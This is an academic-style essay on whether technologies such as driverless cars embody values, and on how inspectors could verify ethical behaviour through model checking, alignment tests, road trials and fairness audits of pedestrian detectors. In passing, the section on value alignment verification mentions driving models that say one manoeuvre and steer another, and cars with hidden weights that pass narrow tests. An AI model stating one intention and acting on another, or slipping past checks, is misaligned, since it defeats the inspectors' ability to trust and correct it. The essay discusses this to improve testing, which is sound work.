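The philosopher Joseph Pitt would object to this whole discussion. He defends the view that technology is neutral, and finds something right in the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. If an artifact embodies a value in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify that value by observing the artifact.
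2. People can't identify values in this way.
3. So artifacts either embody no values or do so only trivially.

Pitt's example is a set of road bridges on Long Island. In a well-known account, which historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses to pass, which kept many black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt asks where the racism is. A drawing of a bridge shows its height, but that is just one number among many. The bridge itself is made of bricks and stones, which have weights and colours, unlike values.

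Miller rejects both premises. Values can be effective because people overlook them, as with dividers on city benches that stop homeless people from lying down. People can also often identify a value by asking what a feature is for. Miller concludes that an artifact embodies a value if its physical features are required to perform a function laden with that value and have no other reasonable justification.

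Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's case against the first premise unconvincing, because a value that is hard to notice may still be identifiable. Heyndels instead replies that Pitt describes artifacts purely as physical objects. A hammer can be bad at what it is for, even though a list of its measurements wouldn't show this. Artifacts also have functions, which historians and social scientists identify through ordinary research. For the bridges, they can examine what Moses wanted and whether buses could get through.

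This reply is persuasive, and it is easier to apply to some vehicles than to a bridge. The planner described earlier gave protecting life a weight of 100 and keeping traffic moving a weight of 1. If an engineer changes the 100 to 10, the car stops slowing for vans. This shows that the number determines how much the car will delay traffic to protect someone, although Pitt could say that it is only a number. A network trained end to end may have no such number to change.

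Pitt also argues that even if artifacts did embody values, so many people make so many decisions about each one that singling out any particular value would be arbitrary. Miller replies that values in technology matter because they last. The low bridges could go on stopping buses long after attitudes to segregation had changed. Old software systems can also last surprisingly long, though they seem easier to replace. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the US nuclear arsenal.

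Pitt worries that attributing values to machines will let people escape blame. Miller answers that calling machines neutral is just as convenient an excuse, since weapons companies can claim that they only supply tools. Van de Poel's account doesn't let a company escape blame by attributing values to its car, because a car gets its values only through what its designers do.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders depart much further from Pitt. They argue that machines can be moral agents without having minds, provided they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A driverless car would probably qualify. Van de Poel accepts that these three properties characterize an artificial agent, but reserves moral agency for beings with intentions, free will and consciousness. One of his reasons is moral, since guidelines requiring respect for human autonomy need some way to distinguish it from a machine's.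 The injured woman has a more practical reason to agree with him, because a car can do wrong in Floridi and Sanders's sense and still be unable to owe her anything.

### Bias that nobody intended

An awkward consequence of van de Poel's first condition is that a system can treat people unfairly without embodying unfairness. Miller describes a camera that became notorious in 2009 because it tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's, and asks readers to imagine a similar fault in a car that has to identify pedestrians. Suppose the car's detector misses one in 1,000 light-skinned pedestrians and three in 1,000 dark-skinned ones, because few dark-skinned people appeared in its training footage. Nobody at the company wanted this or knew about it. On van de Poel's account, the car doesn't embody unfairness because nobody designed it to be unfair.

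Van de Poel raises the problem himself, using the example of a recommender system that systematically traps customers in echo chambers even though its designers wanted only to serve them. He still keeps the condition because, he argues, a bread knife would otherwise embody killing, and artifacts in general would embody every harm anyone could use them for.

Van de Poel's alternative relies on redesign. Once a harm occurs systematically, designers must prevent it, even if they never intended it, by adding the opposite value to their aims and designing for it. Until they do, van de Poel would say that the car fails to embody fairness, not that it embodies unfairness.

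This account is right about what a company should do when it has just learned about its detector, but it is less satisfactory as a description of the car. A bread knife also fails to embody fairness, and nobody criticizes it for that. The difference is that people who build pedestrian detectors ought to design them to work for everyone, so the criticism rests on the designers' duty, and the account of embodied value adds little to it. If that duty begins only when the harm has become systematic, it also begins too late, because the cars may have hit several people by then.

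Heyndels handles the timing better by arguing that people who create new technology for wide use have a great responsibility to assess its possible harms beforehand. A company that never tested its detector on dark-skinned pedestrians is therefore to blame for not knowing, like the manager who avoids asking why her cars keep their speed. Heyndels also holds that an artifact can go against fairness by contributing to social inequality, whatever its designers intended, and that researchers can establish this from data.

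Michael Klenk holds that an artifact embodies a value if, in certain conditions, it gives people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. His account leaves out designers' intentions altogether. An assault rifle makes killing easy, so on this account it embodies something bad even if its designer only wanted to defend a country. Tollon agrees that appealing to designers' intentions has serious problems, and argues that artifacts can come to embody values despite the best of intentions.

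One of Klenk's objections is that, on van de Poel's account, physically identical systems can embody different values. Two companies might make identical cars that slow for parked vans, one to protect pedestrians and the other to reduce its repair bills. For van de Poel, only the first company's cars embody safety, though pedestrians are equally safe in front of either. The difference in intention may matter later, because the second company has no reason to keep the slowing once repairs become cheap. But that is a prediction about future cars, and it seems odd to count it as a property of the present ones.

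Klenk also objects that if the original designers' intentions fix an artifact's value, the artifact can't acquire a new one. Van de Poel can answer this more easily, because he counts some new uses as redesign. If an operator starts selling its cars' camera footage to landlords who want to watch their tenants, and tells its staff how to do it, the cars have a new plan of use and can embody a new disvalue without any change to the hardware.

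Identifying an artifact's values by its effects alone is also difficult, because even a spoon can be used to kill. Killing with a spoon would take far longer than with a rifle, and Klenk recognises that the two shouldn't embody the same value to the same degree. His account therefore needs some way to grade what artifacts make possible.

Van de Poel's second condition, which concerns proper use, allows a compromise. A system could embody a disvalue if it systematically causes the corresponding harm in proper use, whether or not anyone intended it, while the first condition would still apply to positive values. Killing is not a proper use of a bread knife, so the knife would not embody a disvalue just because it can kill. The biased detector would embody one, because it causes harm when a driverless car drives past pedestrians, which is a proper use of the car. Ordinary petrol cars would also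 embody pollution, as many people would already say.

The asymmetry is defensible. A company should get credit for a benefit only if it did something to produce it and is likely to preserve it. But a person the car fails to detect is harmed just as much whether the failure was deliberate or an accident of the training data.

### What an inspector should examine

These disagreements matter to someone who has to inspect the fleet, because each account directs her to different evidence.

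| Account | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Technology is neutral (Pitt) | The people: what they decided and how they use the cars |
| Values lie in what an artifact makes possible (Klenk) | The car: what it does and enables in given conditions |
| Some machines are moral agents (Floridi and Sanders) | The machine's conduct, much as one would judge a person's |
| Values come from design and show in proper use (van de Poel) | Design records, the car in proper use, and the link between them |
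| Unintended functions count too (Heyndels) | The same records, plus data on who benefits and who suffers |

Van de Poel's account requires the most work. At the crosswalk, the inspector would first look for evidence that engineers changed the software to protect hidden pedestrians. Then, once somebody has turned "safety" into a requirement she can test, she would watch whether the car slows beside parked vans. Finally, she would restore the old weight and rerun the scene. If the car still slows, something other than the engineers' change is responsible.

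Klenk doubts that inspectors can learn much about the intentions behind a design, because they can't observe them directly and many different aims could explain the same choice. A company might lower a vehicle's speed to protect pedestrians, reduce tyre wear or keep its insurance premium down. Records help, but they can disappear, and a company can easily write "designed for fairness" on a document. For a fleet already in service, the records are at least recent, and a regulator can demand them as a condition of the permit.

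The definition of proper use also needs checking. In earlier work with Peter Kroes, van de Poel conceded that designers could embody a value by describing an eccentric or unrealistic proper use. A company could declare that its cars are meant for streets where nothing blocks the view, and pass every test of proper use, yet routinely send the cars past parked vans. The inspector should compare the company's description with the streets where the cars drive.

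She also needs the accident data, even though a single crash proves little. The company's records won't show a bias that nobody knew about, and trials won't reveal it if all the test pedestrians have light skin. She would have to count the pedestrians of each skin tone that the cars failed to detect, and in a small fleet it could take years for the difference between missing one in 1,000 and missing three in 1,000 to show up in injuries. If somebody thought to run it, a trial with a few thousand recorded pedestrians of each skin tone could reveal the bias before the cars hit anyone.

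## Checking a vehicle against a moral standard by proof and by test

An inspector can't check a car for "safety" until somebody writes down what safety requires, such as driving at no more than 30 km/h past any crosswalk with a blocked view. This written requirement is called a specification. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people want or what morality requires. If 30 km/h is too fast outside a particular school, a car can pass verification and still endanger children there.

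To verify the car, the inspector can try to prove that it always meets the requirement, or she can test it on a sample of occasions.

### Searching every state

Model checking is proof by exhaustive search. A program takes a property written in formal logic and a model of the system, which sets out the system's possible states and the steps between them. It starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, and checks every state it can reach for a violation. If it finds none, the property holds for the model; otherwise, it returns the path that led to the violation.

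A very small model of the crosswalk could describe the car by its position (far away, near or at the crosswalk), its speed (50 or 30 km/h) and whether it has detected the van. That makes 12 states. At each step the car moves to the next position, and it slows down one step after it detects the van. The property is

$$\Box\,(\text{at crosswalk} \wedge \text{van detected} \rightarrow \text{speed} \leq 30)$$

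where the box means "always". The search finds a violation. If a bus blocks the car's view of the van until the last moment, the car reaches the crosswalk at 50 km/h and only then detects the van. An engineer might never have thought of the bus. She could change the rule so that the car slows for any kerb it hasn't yet observed, and run the search again.

A proof about a model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how some software can be checked directly, by running the actual program in a modified environment that can take it through all its possible executions. The result then applies to the program itself, though engineers still have to model the world around it.

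### An aircraft that ranks its violations

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to decision software for an unmanned aircraft. The software is a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that keeps explicit lists of the information it treats as true, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. In normal flight it uses stored plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. When none of those works, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the principles it risks violating.

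The agent chooses between the labelled plans using a ranked ethical policy. It prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at the highest rank where the two differ. So a plan that violates any number of minor principles beats a plan that violates a single major one.

In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the other aircraft matches the turn and keeps approaching. The planner then offers three plans, whose violations range in rank from 2 to 4, with 4 the most serious.

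| Plan | What it risks violating |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule about turning right (2) |
| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Stay above 500 feet (2); do not hit objects on the ground (3); do not collide with aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, and if that fails it returns to base. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states for each property, which took 21 to 25 seconds. Dennis and colleagues used it to prove that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some principle, every untried plan violated a principle at least as serious.

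That does not quite prove that every alternative was worse. If the agent had tried the emergency landing before returning to base, the four properties that Dennis and colleagues list would still have held, because both plans risk a collision in the air, even though the landing also risks two other violations. They say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

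The researchers also used stand-in planners in these experiments and wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand. A real planner would itself have to determine that a field contains people.

### The emergency landing

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give a formal version of such policies and apply it to an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. They write a principle as $E\varphi$, which means the agent treats it as unethical to cause or allow $\varphi$ to be false. A policy must rank any two principles against each other, but it can rank them equally. The aircraft's four principles, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property.

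An earlier version of the scenario, in which the aircraft is low on fuel, used a finer policy with five ranks: colliding with people (5), damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), flying below 500 feet (2) and damaging the aircraft (1).

| Landing site | Violations under the four principles | Ranks violated in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Harm to people | 5, 2 |
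| Field with power lines | Damage to property | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Empty public road | Damage to property | 4, 2 |
| Empty field | None | Not available |

Under the four principles, the aircraft lands in the empty field if it can, and in the field with people only if there is no other site. The researchers model-checked its behaviour for every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that it lands on the road only when there is no empty field.

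The road and the field with power lines tie, because each violates only the principle about property. An aircraft proven to follow this policy could therefore choose either. The finer policy ranks the road higher, because landing among the power lines also risks hitting something on the ground. Whether the two sites tie therefore depends on how finely somebody chose to describe the damage.

Neither policy accounts for how badly a plan violates a principle or how likely the violation is. A field with one walker in the far corner counts the same as a field full of families. At the crosswalk, a car with such a policy would slow down for every parked van, like the strictly ranked car described earlier.

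### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The proofs about the aircraft verify that the agent follows its ranking. They would have succeeded even if the ranking were terrible.

The paper on unforeseen circumstances accidentally illustrates how a vehicle could pass verification with the wrong policy. In another of its scenarios, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft that is crossing ahead. The text ranks colliding with the manned aircraft as the gravest violation and damaging the unmanned one as the least grave, but the printed program listing numbers the same four principles in the opposite order. By the paper's own definition, an aircraft running that listing should drive straight at the manned aircraft. The listing is presumably a misprint, since Dennis and colleagues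 report that the aircraft turned left. But a model checker would have confirmed that an aircraft with the reversed numbers always followed its policy.

Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that shows why it isn't enough to have the people affected approve a policy first. Its software followed the doctrine of double effect, which among other things forbids using something bad as a means to something good. The designers valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to find their way out. Turning on the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, so the software ruled it out, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

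The numbers all look reasonable, and most people would have approved them. A car could fail in the same way if its designers gave a small negative value to low speed, because the car protects a hidden pedestrian by driving slowly.

The researchers had tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire. Checks like this are useful because people can agree on the right answer in a particular scenario even if they can't agree on a general theory. Dennis and Fisher distinguish them from checks that the software applies its ethical theory correctly, and compare the difference to that between validation and verification. Checking a set of scenarios can reveal a bad policy but can't prove that a policy is good, because it may still fail in a scenario nobody wrote down.

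A policy can also be sound for each decision and still lead to harm over several. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield modelled a robot, two people and a hole on a grid of 25 squares. They proved that when the robot's software chooses between four abstract actions, it selects one that lets a person fall in the hole only if all the others would too. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, and one of the two people fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot first moved to a far corner, close to its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger, and by the time it could, the hole was in the way.

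The software considered only one action at a time, so it could not avoid moves that would leave it with only bad options. A car that passes a parked van at 50 km/h could satisfy the same kind of proof by choosing the least harmful manoeuvre available once the woman steps out. The proof would not cover the earlier decision to pass the van at that speed, which left the car with so few manoeuvres to choose from.

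### Cars designed for checking

These proofs depend on decision software that stores its beliefs, goals and rules in a readable form. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (Umbrello and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes designing driverless cars that way from the start. It uses value sensitive design, in which designers ask the people affected what they value, turn the answers into requirements, and revise both as they learn what the technology allows.

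Umbrello and Yampolskiy recommend that the car use a belief-desire-intention agent to make high-level decisions and separate controllers to carry them out. Engineers could then verify the decisions separately from the steering and braking, and trace why the car chose to slow down. They also point to earlier research that formally verified software for convoys in which cars follow a lead vehicle with a human driver.

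They acknowledge two large limits. The proof would cover the controller code but not the whole vehicle, and the rigid structure rules out built-in learning, planning and adaptation, the abilities that made learned systems attractive. The second limit is awkward for the proposal because they describe the algorithms they want to fit into this structure as machine learning, including neural networks. They leave it to later research whether such algorithms can be combined with the structure.

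Most driverless cars now run on learned networks, so few companies are likely to adopt the whole design. A company could still use it for a smaller part, such as the layer that checks a learned planner's proposed paths. An inspector might then get a proof that the car never follows a path that breaks the 30 km/h rule beside a van it has detected, but the proof would not show that the network detects the van.

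Ghosh and Smith (2025) try to reduce the labour of building models. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, they generate a model automatically from rules about which actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then run model checking on it. They also measure how much computation this takes.

### A few well-chosen questions

If the inspector can't read the decision software, she can question it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest "driver's test" that would settle whether a robot's values agree with a person's. They treat values as weights on features of a situation, so that the value of an outcome is

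$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

where each $f$ is the amount of a feature and each $w$ is its weight. The person's own weights might come from judgements like those collected in surveys about driving.

Brown and colleagues count a robot as exactly aligned if everything it might do is also best by the person's weights. The robot's own weights can differ from the person's, since doubling every weight, for instance, changes no decision.

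Suppose a car's decisions at crosswalks depend on two features, the risk to pedestrians and delay. Let $a$ be the weight against one unit of risk, defined as a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting someone, and $b$ the weight against a second of delay. The car will meet 1,000 kinds of crosswalk. At each one, slowing down reduces the risk but adds delay, so an inspector can calculate the seconds of delay per unit of risk removed. She thinks the car should slow down when this ratio is at most 2.

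She could ask the car about all 1,000 crosswalks, but she needs to ask only about the two closest to her limit. One requires 1.9 seconds per unit and the other 2.2, and no crosswalk has a value between those.

- If the car slows at the first, then $a > 1.9b$.
- If it keeps its speed at the second, then $a < 2.2b$.

Together these two answers mean that $1.9b < a < 2.2b$, which is possible only if both weights are positive. The car must therefore slow down wherever the cost is 1.9 or less and keep its speed wherever it is 2.2 or more. The other 998 crosswalks all fall in one of these two ranges, so no more questions are needed.

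The same idea applies with more features. Each answer rules out half of the possible weights, and the tester looks for the smallest set of questions that leaves only weights that agree with hers. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 for each ordinary square and loses 50 for each square of water. The tester needs to ask only two questions about which route the robot prefers.

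They also tried the method in a driving simulator, where the tester had to infer a person's weights from her choices between pairs of routes. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every set of weights correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

The short tests depend on the strong assumptions that the robot consistently chooses whatever its weights favour and that it uses the same features as the person. Suppose the car has a third weight, which makes it less likely to slow down in poor districts. If both questions are about crosswalks in a rich district, the car passes the test.

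The car's answers must also match what it does. Some driving models write that they will move one way and then steer the other, so their stated preferences would be a poor guide. The inspector could watch the car's actions instead, but Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if she can assume nothing else about the software. For example, a car that picks its speed partly at random could choose correctly every time she observes it and still choose wrongly later.

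An inspector can also examine the weights or reward functions directly if the designers wrote them by hand. According to *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that existing reward functions for automated driving had major flaws, and they proposed eight sanity checks for such functions.

### How many clean trials are enough

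Without assumptions about weights, the inspector has to run the car many times and count violations. Suppose it violates the requirement on a proportion $p$ of occasions. The chance that $n$ independent trials reveal no violation is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $p$, she needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

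For a rate of one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, she needs about 4,700 trials in all to support the same conclusion.

Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires three million clean trials. If each of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California passed one parked van, collecting them would take about 59 days. A company that updated its software every four weeks could not complete the trials on any one version, because four weeks of clean rides would show only that the rate was below about two in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, the cars would hit three people on average during the three million trials.

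The inspector can save a lot of time by staging the dangerous cases. Suppose somebody steps out from behind the van on one pass in 1,000. She could run 3,000 trials in which a dummy steps out every time. If the car never hits the dummy, she can be 95 per cent confident that it would hit fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who step out, or fewer than one person per million passes. This relies on her estimate of how often people step out, and on the dummy looking and moving enough like a person.

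The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the cars will drive in, so three million passes in dry weather don't bound the failure rate in snow.

### What each method misses

| Problem | Proof about the decision software | Questions about weights | Trials on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle misperceives the scene | Missed, because the proof starts from the vehicle's beliefs | Missed if the questions describe the scene for it | Found if it happens often enough in the sample |
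| Part of the vehicle is learned | That part is usually outside the proof | Unreliable unless it behaves as if it had fixed weights | Covered, but only for the version tested |
| The specification is wrong | The proof succeeds anyway | The car may agree with a person who is mistaken | The tester counts the wrong things as violations |

Misperception is the easiest of these to overlook, because the word "proved" suggests a guarantee about the world. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) says only that its aircraft chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof would still hold if the aircraft landed on people lying in long grass because it had recorded the field as empty. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) observes that case studies of ethical software tend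 to gather evidence in very simple ways or assume that something else supplies the facts.

Fisher explains in lecture slides that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why. This is still valuable after an accident. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record with one that speeds because this seems the best way to avoid a crash. A regulator would want different repairs in the two cases, but could not distinguish the cases by the cars' speeds alone.

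For systems that learn their ethics entirely from data, Dennis and Fisher thought in 2024 that formal proof might not be possible for now, and that verification would have to rely more on testing. Retraining a system adds to the testing needed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, and van de Poel both call for regular monitoring throughout a system's lifetime.

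All three methods fail if the specification is wrong, and the error can arise during the routine work of translating a written standard into a formula. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody could feed written standards directly into checking tools. Somebody has to turn "drive with due care near crosswalks" into a formula, and the tool then checks the vehicle against that formula.

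### Whether some programs are beyond checking

A broader objection is that no method can check every program. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, derive this limit from a new version of the trolley problem. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. The software might be harmless, or some rare sequence of signals might make it send a trolley into a group of workers. She hands over the complete code, and a robot guard must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it isn't.

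There is a right answer, and the code determines it. Yet Englert and colleagues prove that no guard running a computer program can get it right for all possible switch software. They rely on Alan Turing's result from 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. (If one could, somebody could write a program that consulted it about itself and then did the opposite.) The argument runs as follows:

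1. Take any program B and an input for it.
2. Write switch software that responds to a signal of $n$ bits by running B for $n$ steps.
3. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone.
4. The software is then dangerous for some signal if, and only if, B eventually stops.
5. So a guard that could judge all switch software could also tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

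The switch software responds promptly to every signal, so the difficulty doesn't come from programs that run forever. Englert and colleagues also imagine drones that land on suspicious cars in a convoy, check whether terrorists have tampered with the cars' autopilots, and use deadly force if so. Any such check would fail on some autopilot, whether tampered or innocent.

The result is weaker for real vehicles because it requires signals of unlimited length. If the switch accepts at most 1,000 bits, the guard can run B for 1,000 steps and see whether it stops. Every car has a finite memory and makes trips of finite length, so in principle somebody could check every case.

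In practice there may be far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a network whose input has $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots has 400 bits, so there are more possible pictures than atoms in the observable universe. Methods that deal with many inputs at once can sometimes avoid trying each one. The obstacle for a car is therefore the amount of computation, which engineers can reduce by designing simpler software.

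The theorem also applies only to a single method meant to work for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that a generalisation of Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from reaching a verdict on a particular program. Model checking settled several questions about one such program, the aircraft's decision software, in under half a minute each.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion. It treats the halting problem as a fundamental limit on artificial moral agents, since a machine can't always determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. But an engineer can prevent an endless search by giving a car's planner a tenth of a second and having the car brake if the planner finds nothing. The car may then make a poor choice, as a hurried person may.

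Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to prove things about arbitrary finished systems. They describe a filter that examines each output of a network and replaces any unacceptable one with a default known to be acceptable. This guarantees that every output passes the filter, but somebody still has to define "acceptable". The design also needs a default that is always safe, and a drone with a failing battery has none. A filter that approves each action separately could still have let the robot walk to the far corner of the grid.

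Englert and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They accept that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial, and recommend that producers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine even when finding one is very hard. Under this rule, the engineer would have to prove that her code was safe. The guard would no longer have to work this out himself, and could reject any software that came without a proof.

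They also worry that governments will use the theorem as an excuse, calling a machine's crime a provably unavoidable exception. A company could make the same excuse to the woman whose leg its car broke. She could rightly reply that the theorem doesn't show that anything was unknowable about the particular program driving the car, and that the company chose to release it.

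## Checking fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability

Fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability are harder to specify than a speed limit beside parked vans, because no instrument measures them. Before an inspector can check that a car is fair, somebody has to decide what a fair car would do differently from an unfair one, and where the difference would show.

### From a value to a test

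In 2013 van de Poel proposed that engineers set out such decisions in a value hierarchy. The value is at the top, the norms below it state what respecting the value involves, and each norm has design requirements under it that are specific enough to build. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes the method as a systematic way to specify values, and mentions chicken housing design as one of van de Poel's examples. An inspector also needs a fourth level, an observable test.

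The table applies this to fairness at the crosswalk, with invented figures.

| | Equal detection | Equal courtesy | Equal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | The car detects everyone about equally well | The car gives way to everyone equally readily | No district gets less protection from hidden dangers |
| Requirement | Miss rates for children and adults differ by at most 2 percentage points | In the same scene, stopping rates differ by at most 1 point between pedestrians | At most 30 km/h beside any crosswalk with a blocked view |
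| Test | Run the detector on thousands of labelled images | Replay one scene with different pedestrians | Compare speed logs from rich and poor districts |

A car that slows down everywhere but often fails to detect children could pass the test for equal protection and fail the one for equal detection. A certificate that simply called this car "fair" would mislead people, so it should name the norm and the requirement that the car met.

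Nobody can deduce a requirement from a value. Van de Poel asks whether a norm is an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. He and Peter Kroes also argued in 2015 that nobody can measure values objectively, because choosing what to measure takes a further value judgement. The 2-point limit in the table involves such a judgement. But once the limit is written down, whether the car meets it is a factual question, and a parent who thinks 2 points is too much can object to that specific limit.

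Some checks don't produce a number. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, break values down into criteria that can be measurable indicators, working practices or cues that people can perceive. For a driverless car, these might be a miss rate, an outside review before each software release, and a light that tells a pedestrian the car has detected her. They also point out that some criteria exclude each other, so people with different interests have to negotiate. For example, a privacy rule that deletes all footage of pedestrians within an hour would leave no footage for auditing miss rates on the streets where the company operates.

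### Watching what goes in and what comes out

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, use such a hierarchy to check systems whose workings nobody can read. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms and then into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. They record each translation as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The requirements form a transparent box around the opaque system. In the observation stage, people check whether the inputs and outputs meet the requirements, by monitoring, simulation or formal verification.

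Their example is software that decides on mortgages. A customer might consider their privacy respected if they reveal only what the tax agency already knows, which requires that no other personal data enter the system. Fairness has at least three readings: between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, and over time. A norm for fairness between customers could be that people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100, get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. A bank could follow this norm and still be unfair over time by changing its policy overnight without warning.

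Bias can enter through the definition of "similar". If the bank compares customers' expected incomes over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs.

The box's limits can also be too tight or too loose. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider capping a mortgage's interest rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, which becomes unworkable if that rate falls to zero. At the crosswalk, a fixed limit of 30 km/h might be needlessly strict on a very wide road, while a requirement to "slow down" would permit 49 km/h.

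The method can be applied to vehicles, but a fairness requirement for a car has to constrain mainly its outputs. A bank can keep ethnicity out of its system, at least directly, by leaving it off the form, whereas a car's cameras record skin colour, wheelchairs and the state of the neighbourhood along with everything else. Testers also couldn't distinguish the red car that brakes for a child from the grey one that brakes for a shadow by watching ordinary drives. They would have to change the scene deliberately, as in the tests of faithfulness described earlier.

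### Which pedestrians the software misses

Researchers have studied equal detection more than any other definition of fairness for driverless cars. They usually compare miss rates, the proportion of pedestrians in a set of images that a detector fails to find.

Early concern was about skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors scored 4 to 10 per cent lower on precision for people with darker skin. Their validation set contained only 100 people with darker skin and 387 with lighter skin, and they calculated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 and 12,000 respectively. They still thought the pattern was unlikely to be entirely spurious because it persisted across many models.

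In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The detectors missed an average of 38.6 per cent of people with dark skin and 31.1 per cent of people with light skin. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of this difference, with gaps of about 30 percentage points each, while the other six had an average gap of a quarter of a point. In the final version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the overall gap is 0.44 points.

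YOLO11, a newer general-purpose detector, also shows little difference between demographic groups. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that it found about 82 to 83 per cent of people in each group and did slightly better for darker skin. The evidence that current detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often is therefore weak, although an individual detector could still do so.

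The evidence about children is much stronger. In the final version of Li and colleagues' study, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap remained when the researchers discarded up to four-fifths of the adults to bring the groups closer in size. They attribute the gap mainly to children appearing smaller in the image.

That explanation might tempt a company to compare only children and adults who appear equally large, and the gap could then disappear. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that audits often confuse unjustifiable bias with the influence of legitimate factors, and for a hiring system it makes sense to compare applicants with the same qualifications. Adjusting for apparent size would help an engineer find the cause of the gap, but it wouldn't make children any safer, because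 a child can't change her height and a car that fails to detect her can hit her whatever the reason.

### Two measures, opposite verdicts

An inspector who has chosen equal detection and decided to compare children with adults still has to choose a measure. The table uses Li and colleagues' final figures for two of the detectors in dry weather.

| | Faster R-CNN | ALFNet | Fairer by this measure |
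|---|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 4.4% | 25.0% | |
| Children missed | 23.1% | 47.3% | |
| Difference between miss rates | 18.7 points | 22.3 points | Faster R-CNN |
| Children's miss rate divided by adults' | 5.3 | 1.9 | ALFNet |

ALFNet does better on the ratio largely because it misses so many adults. A company could improve its ratio without helping anyone by making its detector miss more adults.

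A third measure, the "four-fifths rule", adds to the confusion. Under this guideline from US employment law, a group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If detection counts as success, Faster R-CNN just passes, since it finds 76.9 per cent of children and 95.6 per cent of adults. Yet it is about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

Parents would surely choose the detector that misses 23 per cent of children over the one that misses 47 per cent, whatever the ratios. A sensible requirement would therefore first cap the miss rate for every group, then limit the differences between groups.

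### When a pass stops holding

A result also depends on the conditions of the test. In the 2023 version of Li and colleagues' study, detectors missed about 20 per cent of both men and women by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of men and 40.1 per cent of women. A certificate based on daytime images would not reveal this difference. The final version of the study still lists women among the pedestrians whom detectors are more likely to miss.

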